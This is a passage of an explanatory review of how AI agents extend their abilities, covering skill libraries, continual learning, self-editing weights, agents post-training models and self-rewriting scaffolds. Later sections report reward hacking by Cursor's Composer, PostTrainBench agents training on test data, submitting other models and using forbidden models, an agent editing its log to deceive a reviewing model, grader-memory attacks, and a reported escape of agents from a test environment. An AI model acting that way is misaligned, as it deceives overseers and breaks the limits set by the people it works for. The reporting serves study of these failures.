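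The ranking was similar on a second benchmark with 100 separate test cases. MUSE-Autoskill succeeded on 43 per cent of them with no skills, 48 per cent with its own skills and 72 per cent with human-written ones.

A skill that only makes an agent more reliable can still be worth writing. MUSE-Autoskill typically used 364,000 tokens to write one. Using the skill reduced a typical run from 579,000 tokens to 499,000, so about five uses would save as many tokens as it took to write. It also shortened a typical run from 12 minutes to seven.

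### A robot that asks to be taught

An agent that cannot find a successful method itself can ask someone to show it one. *BioAgent* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed laboratory robot that does this. Its software turns a written laboratory procedure into a list of required operations, which a person reviews. The software then looks for a stored skill, or a combination of skills, that covers each operation, and marks any uncovered operation as a gap.

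For each missing skill, the software chooses a way to build it, such as replaying a recorded movement or using a neural network that predicts movements from camera images. If the available tools are not good enough, it requests a demonstration, which a person gives by steering the arms with virtual-reality controls. The new skill enters the library only after it succeeds in at least 60 per cent of practice trials and then works in sequence with the others.

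Zhang and colleagues gave the robot two tasks in succession. In the first, it had to add liquid to a plate of small wells and put the plate in an incubator. In the second, it had to take the plate out and wash it.

| | Loading the plate | Washing the plate |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 20 | 31 |
| Skills stored at the start | 0 | 20 |
| Gaps found | 20 | 7 |
| Requests for teaching | 26 | 9 |
| Demonstrations people gave | 180 | 54 |
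| Human time | 360 minutes | 114 minutes |
| Successful runs out of 50 | 33 | 29 |

For the second task, the robot reused 17 skills unchanged, revised two and learned five new ones. It needed less than a third as much human time as for the first task, although the second was longer. The saving was partly due to the tasks' similarity, as they shared 19 skills. A procedure from another kind of laboratory would require more new skills.

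All seven gaps that the software marked in the second task were real. Spotting them was easier than judging one's own skill at chess, because the robot only had to check a human-reviewed list against a library of tested skills, not estimate its own ability.

The finished skills succeeded in 96.9 per cent of trials on average, compared with 41 to 54 per cent for three other systems that the researchers adapted to the same robot. One of the three received no additional training, so its comparison with BioAgent is less fair. But small failure rates add up over a long procedure. If each of 20 steps succeeds 96.9 per cent of the time, all 20 succeed in only 53 per cent of runs (0.969²⁰). On the first task, the robot completed 54 per cent of its runs when it could not correct its mistakes and 66 per cent when it could.

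### How stored skills go wrong

Even a skill drawn from a successful run can record a method that worked by luck. In one MUSE-Autoskill task, the agent had to control the temperature in a simulated building. It succeeded in 80 per cent of runs without a skill and in 20 per cent with the one it had written. The skill's tuning procedure suited the random variation in the original run but sometimes produced unstable settings in later runs.

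A sound skill doesn't help if the agent fails to open it or picks the wrong one instead. *SkillJuror* (2026) cites work on larger libraries which found that agents may fail because they select the wrong skill, as well as because the extra text burdens the context. Choosing becomes harder as a library grows because more of its descriptions resemble each other.

The descriptions also take up space. *Phronix* (Devarajan, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) automatically turns an agent's work into tools and instructions. Once it had learned around 1,150 tools, their descriptions added about 95,000 tokens to every request. When there are more than 64 tools, Phronix therefore stops listing them individually and gives the agent two general tools for reaching them. Too much material can reduce the benefit even when people wrote it. In Li and colleagues' tests, tasks with two or three human-written skills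 gained 19.0 percentage points, compared with 10.1 for tasks with four or more.

Skills do not always carry over to another agent. Lin and colleagues gave skills from three agents to a fourth, Hermes, which scored 37.2 per cent without any. Skills from MUSE-Autoskill raised its score to 51.9 per cent and those from Claude Code to 46.0 per cent, but with skills from Codex it scored 37.0 per cent. All four agents ran on the same model, so the experiment tested only a change of scaffold. A skill that suits one model might still omit information that another needs.

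There is less evidence on whether self-written skills help with new tasks. After working through 30 software repair tasks once to fill its library, Phronix solved 87 to 91 per cent of them on a later pass, depending on the model. The same models without Phronix solved 27 to 65 per cent, but they had one attempt at each task, while Phronix had up to five. The result mainly shows that an agent can keep a solution and repeat it with little effort. During the first pass, when each task was new, Phronix solved 67 to 88 per cent. Tools from earlier tasks may have helped, but so may the extra attempts.

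### What remains after the session

Devarajan and colleagues asked Claude Code, running on GPT-5.5, to install a program that records how software reads and writes files, and to connect it to a genetics workflow. The agent succeeded after 50 tool calls, during which it discovered that the installation needed an additional setting. It saved no script, skill or note from the run, so another session would have had to discover the setting again. Claude Code can store skills and notes, but the user would have had to ask it to save them and to know which of the 50 calls were worth keeping.

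Phronix records each action as it happens, and a background process turns the records into tools and instructions while the agent works, without anyone having to ask. It can save them in the project's folder, where colleagues get them with the code, or in the user's folder, where they are available for other projects. MUSE-Autoskill keeps its skills and notes between sessions, and BioAgent keeps a library of skills with a record of how each one performed.

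Li and colleagues, by contrast, deleted the isolated machine after every trial, along with anything the agent had saved there, so that one run could not influence another.

In all these systems, people built the storage and arranged for later sessions to read it. The agents wrote much of the content, and in Phronix and MUSE-Autoskill they did so without being asked for each skill. A coding agent with permission to write files could set up a simple library for itself, but something would still have to direct later sessions to it.

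## Learning that changes the model itself

An agent that saves a chess engine as a skill will win more games, but its underlying model won't get better at chess unless the model's weights change. Continual learning means improving over time while keeping older abilities. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) applies the term both to changes in a network's weights and to changes in what an agent stores outside them, such as notes.

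### Why a model in use does not learn

Training needs a desired output or a reward, and ordinary use seldom supplies either. A user who gets a bad answer may just leave. Training also requires calculating how each weight contributed to the error, which takes extra memory and computing. And if a company runs one set of weights for all its users, anything the model learns from one user affects the others.

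*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a released model is that it loses its certification. Benchmark results, safety reviews and integration tests apply to one exact set of weights, and training changes those weights. The paper proposes a training method that leaves the released file unchanged. This can solve only part of the problem, because reviewers test how a model behaves, and a model that has learned something behaves differently.

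A stored note avoids most of these difficulties. It is quick to write and easy to undo, and people can read it. But the agent has to open the note and follow it, and the text takes up context each time it is used. Changed weights affect every answer without being looked up, including ones that should have stayed the same. They do not necessarily generalise better either. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which models could generalise more flexibly from context than from further training.

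### How new training damages old abilities

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities through new training. Suppose a network has only two weights, and it multiplies each of its two inputs by its own weight and adds the results. Its old task is to output 2 for the inputs (1, 1), which it does with the weights (1, 1). Its new task is to output 3 for the inputs (1, 0). At first it outputs 1, so training raises the first weight to 3. The second weight stays at 1 because it is multiplied by 0 and has no effect on the error. The network now gets the new task right, but on the old task it outputs 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2.

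The network could have handled both tasks with the weights (3, −1), since 3 − 0 = 3 and 3 − 1 = 2. It lost the old task because nothing in the new training depended on it. Mixing old examples into the new training, which researchers call replay, would have led to those weights.

Thomson Reuters had the same problem with commercial models. A fairly simple round of extra training improved the models on the company's target tasks but made them worse at other things, according to *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026).

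*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) measures forgetting over a series of K tasks as

BWT = (1 / (K − 1)) · Σ (R(K, k) − R(k, k)),

where the sum runs over every task k except the last. R(k, k) is the score on task k just after the system has learned it, and R(K, k) is the score on the same task at the end of the series. Suppose a system scores 70 and 60 on the first two of three tasks when it learns them, and 50 and 55 at the end. Its BWT, short for backward transfer, is (−20 − 5) / 2 = −12.5. A positive value would mean that later learning had improved the earlier tasks.

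### SEAL writes its own training material

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) presents SEAL, a method in which a language model writes the text for its own training. In the main experiment, a model with seven billion weights reads a short passage and must later answer questions about it without seeing the passage. The model first writes a list of the passage's implications, which the researchers call a self-edit. A training program then adjusts the model until it predicts the passage and the list well.

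The program changes only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the original ones. A typical 4,096 × 4,096 grid has 16.8 million weights. An adapter can represent a change to the whole grid as the product of two thin grids, 4,096 × 32 and 32 × 4,096, which together have 262,144 weights, or 1.6 per cent as many. Removing the adapter restores the original model.

SEAL learns to write useful self-edits through two nested loops:

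```
repeat:
    take a passage and its questions
    let the model write five self-edits
    for each self-edit:                        (inner loop)
        train a copy of the model on it
        test the copy without the passage
    train the model to write more              (outer loop)
        self-edits like the best one
```

The inner loop puts facts into the weights, and the outer loop trains the model to write better training material. The program discards the copies after testing them, so after this stage the model keeps the skill but not the facts in the passages. The reward is 1 for the self-edit that raised the score most and 0 for the rest. Zweiger and colleagues chose this rule after more common forms of reinforcement learning proved unstable. Each round tested five self-edits for each of 50 passages, three times each. These 750 small training runs took about six hours on two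 high-end chips.

After two rounds, the researchers tested SEAL on 200 new passages with 974 questions.

| Training material | One passage at a time | All 200 together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and implications by the same model before SEAL training | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and implications by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and implications by SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

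Training on the passage alone made almost no difference, so getting a text into the weights does not ensure that the model can use it. The implications helped because they presented the same facts in several forms. Zweiger and colleagues emphasise that SEAL outdid the much larger GPT-4.1, but with single passages its lead was about seven questions. Its 4.4-point lead on the combined passages is better evidence. They also chose passages that the model could already understand in context. For any one of these passages, saving the text as a note would have been easier and probably more accurate.

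In a second experiment, SEAL chose how to train on puzzles from ARC, the test of unstated rules on coloured grids. It picked which altered copies of the examples to use, how fast to change the weights and how long to train. It made five attempts at each of eight new puzzles, and 29 of the 40 attempts (72.5 per cent) succeeded. Before the outer loop trained it, the same model succeeded in only eight of 40. It solved none of the puzzles when the examples were only placed in its context, and all of them when people chose the training settings. The researchers had picked puzzles that this small model could solve with the right training, so the score measures how well SEAL chose its settings and is weak evidence of its general ability at ARC.

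Zweiger and colleagues also fed SEAL a stream of passages, updated its weights after each one, and retested it on all the earlier ones. Its scores on earlier passages declined gradually as the updates accumulated but did not collapse. The reward covered only the current passage, so SEAL was not trained to preserve older facts. The researchers suggest penalising self-edits that lower scores on earlier passages.

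A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), points out that SEAL uses a fixed template and training procedure. People also supplied the questions that determined the reward. Zweiger and colleagues propose letting the model write these questions while it can still see the passage. Other systems already generate their own training problems.

### Training for one problem

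Test-time training adjusts a model's weights for the problem it is trying to solve. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that the method had become a leading one for language models on ARC puzzles. The model trains on a puzzle's own examples before it answers. Three examples, each rotated and mirrored into all eight orientations, would give it 24 to train on.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024) trains a separate adapter for each ARC puzzle. Sharing one adapter across tasks made results worse on ARC but better on a set of hard language problems. What a model learns from one ARC puzzle apparently helps little with the next, as one would expect, since each puzzle has its own rule.

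The training can be quick. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025) reports 12 seconds per puzzle for one model and 51 for another on a consumer graphics card. However, both models had already trained on ARC-style puzzles on a more powerful chip, the first for 15 hours and the second for 98. The program went back to this trained model before each new puzzle, so it kept nothing from earlier ones. The model's scope widened for under a minute and then returned to what it had been.

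Adjusting a model's weights can be worthwhile for a single answer, even if the weights aren't worth keeping afterwards. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) runs reinforcement learning on one unsolved problem, rewarding the model for, say, the speed of the program it writes. With an open model, the method set new records on almost every problem the researchers tried, including competition programming and the analysis of single-cell data. Forgetting matters much less here because the adjusted model has to solve only one problem, and anyone can then use the resulting program without the model.

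### Learning from one task to the next

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents improve over a series of related tasks. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. Halfway through, the database changes, and part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

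The benchmark compares each system with itself when it starts every task afresh:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25 per cent. The best result was 25.4 per cent, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context. The same model gained 18.2 per cent when it kept a notepad instead. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1 per cent with its full history and 8.6 per cent with ACE, a system that maintains a written playbook and cost more than three times as much to run. Some of these figures are uncertain by up to nine points, so the exact ranking means little, but even the best system achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. Agents often held on to early mistakes or failed to reuse what they had found. Asawa and colleagues did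 not test any method that changes weights, and the newest model they used dates from April 2026.

In November 2026, Mirtaheri and colleagues directly compared two ways for an agent to learn, using a model with nine billion weights and 109 tasks in four environments. In one condition, the agent kept records of earlier successful attempts in its context. In another, it updated an adapter by reinforcement learning, which compared 16 attempts at the same task and made the better ones more likely. A third condition combined the two. The researchers scored each task before the agent had learned anything from it, so any gain had to come from earlier tasks.

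| Success rate | Neither | Weights | Context | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing a code library | 13.4% | 21.8% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| Operating a set of apps | 57.7% | 61.3% | 78.2% | 74.5% |
| Measuring in a simulated laboratory | 15.6% | 31.8% | 53.2% | 58.1% |
| Correcting database queries | 28.5% | 33.1% | 32.7% | 36.3% |
| Average | 28.8% | 37.0% | 49.4% | 51.6% |

On average, retained records helped far more than weight updates. Adding weight updates to the records brought another 2.2 points, though some of that gain could be chance. With a different rule for choosing records, which also admitted failed attempts, weight updates added 6.3 points and helped in all 20 series of tasks. The kind of training also mattered. A second method trained the model to match the predictions it would make if it could see a successful attempt or the feedback on a failed one. Used alone, this method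 lowered the average to 27.1 per cent.

Agents with records of the apps almost stopped looking up documentation, because the records already showed how the apps worked. But on the database, agents with records increasingly submitted answers without running a test query. Reinforcement learning restored much of this checking, and the agents still looked up less in the other environments. The records were a good source of facts about an environment, but the training seems to have been better at instilling the habit of checking.

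### Composer learns from its users

A model in commercial use can also learn from experience. Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its coding model Composer on users' responses to it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new version for lost abilities and releases it if the results are good.

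In a comparison on real users, the gains were small: Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent. Composer learns from its users collectively, so one programmer's corrections are only one influence among many on the next version. Cursor says it is exploring versions for particular organisations. Most other assistants' weights change only when their makers release a new version.

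Composer also learned to exploit mistakes in the reward. Cursor originally left out examples with incorrect tool calls, so Composer began making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. At another point it avoided risky edits by asking the user questions, because it lost nothing for code it did not write. Cursor's staff found both problems and corrected the reward. An agent that retrained itself without such supervision might have counted the broken calls as progress.

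### Are notes enough?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed think that agents must keep learning from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises their argument that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent's approximations need constant updating. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind their training method. SEAL's gradual forgetting shows that ordinary updates still have the problem, but it does not refute Sutton's claim because SEAL did not use that method.

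*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* also concludes that prompts alone are insufficient in most settings. It compared eight methods on one small model. GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions, improved the model's results on financial questions by almost 40 per cent, but nearly all of that gain disappeared when it moved on to biology. This was partly because GEPA carried one evolving prompt from task to task. A library with separate notes for finance and biology would not have had to overwrite one with the other.

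Some weight changes did better in that test. One method, which keeps the model close to its earlier predictions, was the only one to finish all three tasks at or above its starting level. The same constraint was harmful when facts changed. After training on three monthly sets of changes to Wikipedia, the method's score on facts that had not changed fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. GEPA learned the new facts best, and its score on the unchanged ones fell only from 0.32 to 0.26.

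Support for the view that long contexts and notes suffice comes mainly from how systems are built. ACE and Mem0, which retrieves relevant memories for each new step, leave the weights unchanged and improve what the model reads. Developers can build such systems without believing that notes are enough for every skill. The results of Mirtaheri and colleagues favour this approach for an agent that must quickly learn its way around a new environment. The low gains that Asawa and colleagues measured count against the stronger claim that notes are enough for every skill, though a method that changes the weights might have scored no better on the same tasks.

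By contrast, *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) found that weight updates with replay carried over better to later situations and caused less forgetting than learning in context, though it tested this on only one adversarial task. Lorica also reports that models passed only 11 per cent of internal coding tests at C3 AI, a software company, when they merely looked up information about its private programming system. Agents and tools raised this to about 60 per cent, but each response took around two minutes. C3 AI offers these figures to explain why it trains its own models, although most of the improvement it reports came without any training.

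To play chess well, a model needs only a note with the command that starts Stockfish, unless the rules forbid engines. If they do, the best note is a page of chess advice, but a model that has read good advice can still overlook a threat to its queen. Playing well without help requires judging thousands of different positions, and AlphaZero stored that ability in its weights.

### Who decides to train

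In November 2026, a model changed its own weights without a training program. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) gave an open 27-billion-weight model access to its weights and graded answers, along with the means to run itself. The model worked out why it was failing and edited the weights responsible. The share of unseen problems it solved then rose by 6.6 percentage points. In one family of models, only the largest could do this, while the smaller ones made no edit or damaged themselves. Ren and colleagues trace the idea of a network that modifies itself to work in the early 1990s by Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author of their survey.

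These methods leave different decisions to the model.

| Method | Who chose the task | What defined success | When training happened | What the model chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | Researchers | Questions or puzzles with known answers | After each passage or puzzle, by a fixed program | Its training text or settings |
| Test-time training on ARC | The test's designers | The puzzle's own examples | Before each answer, by a fixed program | Nothing about the training |
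| *Learning to Discover at Test Time* | Researchers | A score, such as a program's speed | During work on the problem, by a fixed program | The attempts it learned from |
| Mirtaheri and colleagues | Researchers | Each benchmark's automatic grader | After every round of attempts | Its attempts |
| *CLaaS* | Researchers | The researchers' adversarial task | During use, by the system around the model | Its actions |
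| Composer | Users | Cursor's reward, based on users' responses | On Cursor's schedule | Its replies and edits |
| *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* | Researchers | Graded answers | In an experiment the researchers set up | Which weights to change, and how |

In every case, people or fixed programs decided that training should happen. Even a model that edits its own weights depends on the quality of the grades it receives. In one database task that Mirtaheri and colleagues describe, the grader rejected correct totals because the rows were not in a particular order, which the instructions had not specified. Training on this grade would teach a model to match the grader's row order rather than to work better with databases.

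An agent with access to its weights and permission to change them could train itself to play chess, using Stockfish to grade its play. Agents can already train other models, and it would be wise for this one to train a separate copy of itself, because a failed update to its own weights could damage the abilities it needs to notice and repair the mistake.

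## Building and improving other AI systems

An agent that cannot download a chess engine, and can write only a weak one, could train a neural network to play. Developing a new AI system is the most demanding way to gain an ability, because the agent has to find data, run the training and judge the result. To widen its scope this way, an agent can train a specialist model and call it as a tool, improve the scaffold it runs in, or help build the next general model, which then replaces it.

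### Training a specialist model

A language model begins as a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Companies turn it into an assistant by post-training it, for example on instructions paired with good answers. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can do this post-training. Each agent got a base model, a benchmark to train it for, one high-end chip, internet access and ten hours, but no code or data to start from. The rules forbade training on the test questions or submitting a different model. Four base models and seven benchmarks made 28 combinations.

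In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Google's Gemma-3-4B to write short programs. It first tested the model, which solved none of 20 sample problems. It then searched the web for training data and wrote a filter to remove examples that resembled the test. Its first training run, on about 203,000 examples, timed out after almost six hours, so it cut the number to 20,000. The trained model would not load because a file was missing, so the agent found and downloaded it. The model then solved 28.7 per cent of the problems, and a last round of training raised this to 37.3 per cent. The agent's model calls cost $4.62, and using the chip cost up to about $30. The makers' own post-trained versions of the four base models average 71.5 per cent on this test.

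The overall score is an average in which each benchmark has the weight

w = 1 / (official score − base score),

where the official score is that of the makers' versions. On competition mathematics the official models lead the base models by 27.5 points, and on grade-school word problems by 66.6. A point gained in competition mathematics therefore counts 66.6 / 27.5 = 2.4 times as much.

| Who did the post-training | Overall | Function calling | Grade-school maths | Creative writing |
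|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (base models) | 7.5 | 1.5 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| Nobody, with examples in the context | 18.1 | 1.7 | 45.0 | 7.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 75.9 | 41.0 | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9 | 47.1 | 68.9 | 36.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 | 94.4 | 69.5 | 26.4 |
| TrainExplorer, with GLM-5.2 | 39.0 | 92.0 | 78.5 | 34.7 |
| The models' makers | 51.1 | 85.0 | 87.0 | 70.2 |

Opus 4.6 was the best agent when Rank and colleagues published their results in March 2026. The scores for the newer agents come from *TrainExplorer* (November 2026).

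A few examples in the context, with no training, lifted the base models to 18.1 (second row), not far below the best agent of March. Base models often fail because they answer in the wrong format. On a multiple-choice science test they scored 8.5 per cent, although random guessing would give 25. Rank and colleagues expected that teaching a model to follow instructions and format its answers would raise its overall score to around 30, which the best agents have now passed. They expected that getting much further would take reinforcement learning, learning from a stronger model or a new method.

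Agents did better than professional developers at training models for function calling, which means writing correct tool calls. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for Google's version. Google was building a general assistant, while the agent used its whole budget on one skill, so the result doesn't show that the agent is the better engineer. But an agent that needs a specialist model to call as a tool doesn't need that model to be good at anything else. A stronger reason for caution is that the same agent repeatedly trained on this benchmark's test questions in other runs, apparently because the public dataset labels them "train".

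Other agents broke the rules more knowingly. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of the science test and repeated them ten times. Kimi K2.5 failed to train one model and submitted the maker's version instead. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's models to write training data, struggled for hours, and then used them anyway, probably because the restriction was no longer in its context. Opus 4.6 scored highest but also broke the rules most often, with 12 violations in 84 runs. A second model checked every run, and any run it flagged received the base model's score.

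Honest runs mostly fell short because the agents stuck to one approach. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examined 1,338 runs and found that agents reliably carried out the strategy they had chosen. In one run, Claude Code raised a model's score on grade-school maths from 10 to 65 per cent within four hours, then kept adjusting the same recipe. Nearly all the agents that Rank and colleagues tested relied on training models to imitate worked examples, and many stopped hours before the deadline.

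TrainExplorer tries to reduce this attachment to the first idea. It gives a team of agents a library drawn from more than 300 research papers and lets them change only one part of the training at a time, so they can tell which change helped. With the same underlying model, GLM-5.2, TrainExplorer scored 39.0 and the ordinary Claude Code scaffold scored 31.7. Removing the planning stage that uses the library lowered the score on the smallest base model from 37.8 to 32.5. People built that library, so some of the gain came from their choice of papers.

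AI models can be trained to train other models. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes an open model with about 35 billion weights that learned from records of earlier post-training runs. The model scored 29.95 on PostTrainBench, slightly above GPT-5.5 in the same comparison.

How much an agent can improve a model depends heavily on the model it starts with. In *AUTOEMBED*, El Assadi, Chung and Shah (2026) had four agents train embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can find texts with similar meanings. Again the agents had one chip and ten hours. All four raised a raw model's score from 38.0 to between 58.2 and 62.8. The best came within 1.5 points of a published model of the same size, although it remained 14 points behind at retrieving documents. None meaningfully improved a model that was already strong. An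 agent would do better to download the published model when there is one. Training is more useful when no such model exists, which may be the case for an unusual kind of document.

In all these tests, the trained model went to the graders. To extend its own scope, the agent would also have to keep the model, find a machine to run it on, and call it when a later task needed it. These steps are much easier than training the model.

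### Rewriting the scaffold

An agent can improve the program around its model without changing the model itself. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was beneficial. Such a proof is practically impossible for a real agent. Extra tools, for example, may help one model and confuse another. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests changes instead of requiring proof that they are beneficial.

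The system keeps an archive of coding agents, which starts with one simple agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. It then runs for 80 rounds, each of which goes as follows.

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. An agent's chance rises with its score and falls with the number of children it already has, but is never zero.
2. A model reads the records of the parent's attempts at benchmark tasks and proposes one new feature.
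3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which makes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on one benchmark the best agents go on to a further 140.
5. The system adds the agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

As a rough example of the first step, suppose one agent solves 50 per cent of its tasks and has five children, while another solves 30 per cent and has one. Dividing score by children gives 0.10 and 0.30, so the weaker agent is three times as likely to be the next parent. This keeps the search from concentrating on descendants of an early success. The best agent's ancestors included two agents that scored below their own parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

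The agents' score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench, which tests repairs to real Python projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents gave themselves an editor that could show and replace a few lines instead of a whole file. They also began making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best. When the original agent did all the rewriting instead of the improved agents, progress soon levelled off. There was also less progress when the system kept only the latest working version.

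The best agent in a search usually scores highest partly by luck. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, the winner scored 38.0 per cent, over seven points more than on the full benchmark. Tests on benchmarks other than the one used in the search are more convincing. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score, though the agent developed on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench. The new scaffold also improved the performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model it had never run with, which solved 59.5 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0 per cent in the original scaffold.

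In Ren and colleagues' notation, the search changed Σ but not θ. The SWE-bench agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet throughout, so the gain came from better use of abilities the model already had. The benchmark and the rules for choosing parents and keeping agents also stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues mention that an agent could in principle rewrite the program that trains its model, but they did not try it. Even without this, one run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

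Later systems have changed some of the parts that earlier ones kept fixed. Ren and colleagues explain that the Huxley-Gödel Machine (2026) chooses a parent agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs. Hyperagents (2026) goes further by letting the system edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that this produced gains across different domains. Live-SWE-Agent needs no separate search and revises its own tools while it works on a task.

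Agents in late 2026 can also write a good scaffold in one attempt. *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave agents six hours to build a programming scaffold using only Python's standard library. Claude Opus 5.5's scaffold scored 0.468, compared with 0.438 for Claude Code, the commercial scaffold in which Opus was running. The difference is small. The new scaffold was worse at writing fast code for chips, and it solved three of six bug-fixing runs, compared with two for Claude Code. Still, the Darwin Gödel Machine needed 80 rounds to turn a simple scaffold into one that matched good open-source scaffolds.

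### Helping to build the next general model

Building a specialist or a better scaffold doesn't give an agent a more capable model to run on. That requires building a new general model, which involves far more than post-training. Singularity-Bench tests agents on six parts of this work, giving them four to twelve hours for each, no internet access, and only basic starting code. Zhou and colleagues compared the results with established human-made systems on the same hardware.

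| Task | Measure | Claude Opus 5.5 | Human-made system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a language model from scratch | Perplexity (lower is better) | 12.77 | 14.17 |
| Prepare a base model for reinforcement learning | Accuracy after that training | 31.9% | 17.5% |
| Train a coding agent by reinforcement learning | Tasks solved | 53.3% | 53.9% |
| Run a large model for many requests | Simulated income per chip-hour | $11.52 | $8.18 |
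| Write a scaffold for programming | Average score | 0.468 | 0.438 |
| Share 16 chips among 28 models | Speed and completion | 0.510 | 0.460 |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 12.77 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 12.77 equally likely tokens.

Opus 5.5 won five of the six tasks and practically tied on the other. Its average score was 1.25, where 1 is the human-made system's score on each task. The other ten combinations of model and scaffold averaged 0.60. A good part of the lead comes from the second task, without which Opus would average 1.14. On that task, five of the other agents did worse than a mixture with equal shares of every dataset.

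Zhou and colleagues show that an agent can now build most of the machinery of AI development at a modest scale, for about $425 in model calls. They also suggest that Opus 5.5 may have the skills needed for AI to take over its own development, but their evidence doesn't establish this. The agents trained language models with just over a billion weights, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. The human-made systems were published recipes and general software that the researchers adapted to the time limit, so no team of experts spent the same twelve hours on the same problem. Each task also came with a goal and a number to improve.

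AI companies already use their models to help build and improve AI systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI writes most of the code at major AI companies. The programmer Simon Willison puts Anthropic's share at 80 per cent. In April 2026, according to the news site SiliconANGLE, OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 had helped speed up the cluster of chips it runs on, and that one change made the model produce tokens over 20 per cent faster. Anthropic said that month that it was using Claude to speed up its safety research.

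AI's share of the code can overstate its share of the research. If a researcher has an idea and an agent writes the whole program to test it, AI has written all the code but made few of the decisions. People also still decide whether to train a model at all. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company paused its own model training in July 2026 after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a January 2026 essay that Glenn Lockwood quotes, Amodei wrote that AI might be "only 1–2 years away" from building the next generation autonomously.

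### What the score decides

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, can only work on problems for which people can write an automatic scorer. It keeps a collection of programs, has language models propose changes to the promising ones, and runs every new version through the scorer. For a sorting routine, the scorer could check that the output is in order and time the run. Versions that score well stay in the collection and become the starting point for further changes. Rank and colleagues credit this kind of search with algorithmic discoveries.

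The same is true, though less visibly, of training a specialist or rewriting a scaffold. Most changes an agent tries don't help, so it has to try many to find the few that do. If every agent the Darwin Gödel Machine produced had attempted 60 tasks, there would have been 4,800 repairs to judge. Automatic tests make judging that many feasible. They also determine what counts as an improvement, because the search keeps any change that raises the score, whether or not it is what people wanted.

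An agent can mistake a better metric for a better model. Ding and Zhan (2026), in *Trains but Doesn't Learn*, describe runs in which the loss falls and every signal looks healthy, yet the finished model is no better than the base model. In AutoEmbed, six submissions used prompts that depended on the name of the test task. One of them contained a model byte-for-byte identical to the original, and prompts produced two thirds of that submission's gain. El Assadi and colleagues leave open whether this is cheating, because the answer depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. A user whose tasks have different names would gain little from such prompts.

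Zhou and colleagues looked for deliberate cheating by having language models devise and carry out attacks on their benchmark. One submitted program searched the grader's memory for the answers while the grader was running it. Another attack produced training text with a banned model and then edited the agent's log, which deceived the model that reviewed the run. Stricter software caught every attack the researchers reported. The attacking models were told to cheat, but in an informal run of an earlier version, an agent broke the rules without being told to. It tested its scaffold on models it was not supposed to use.

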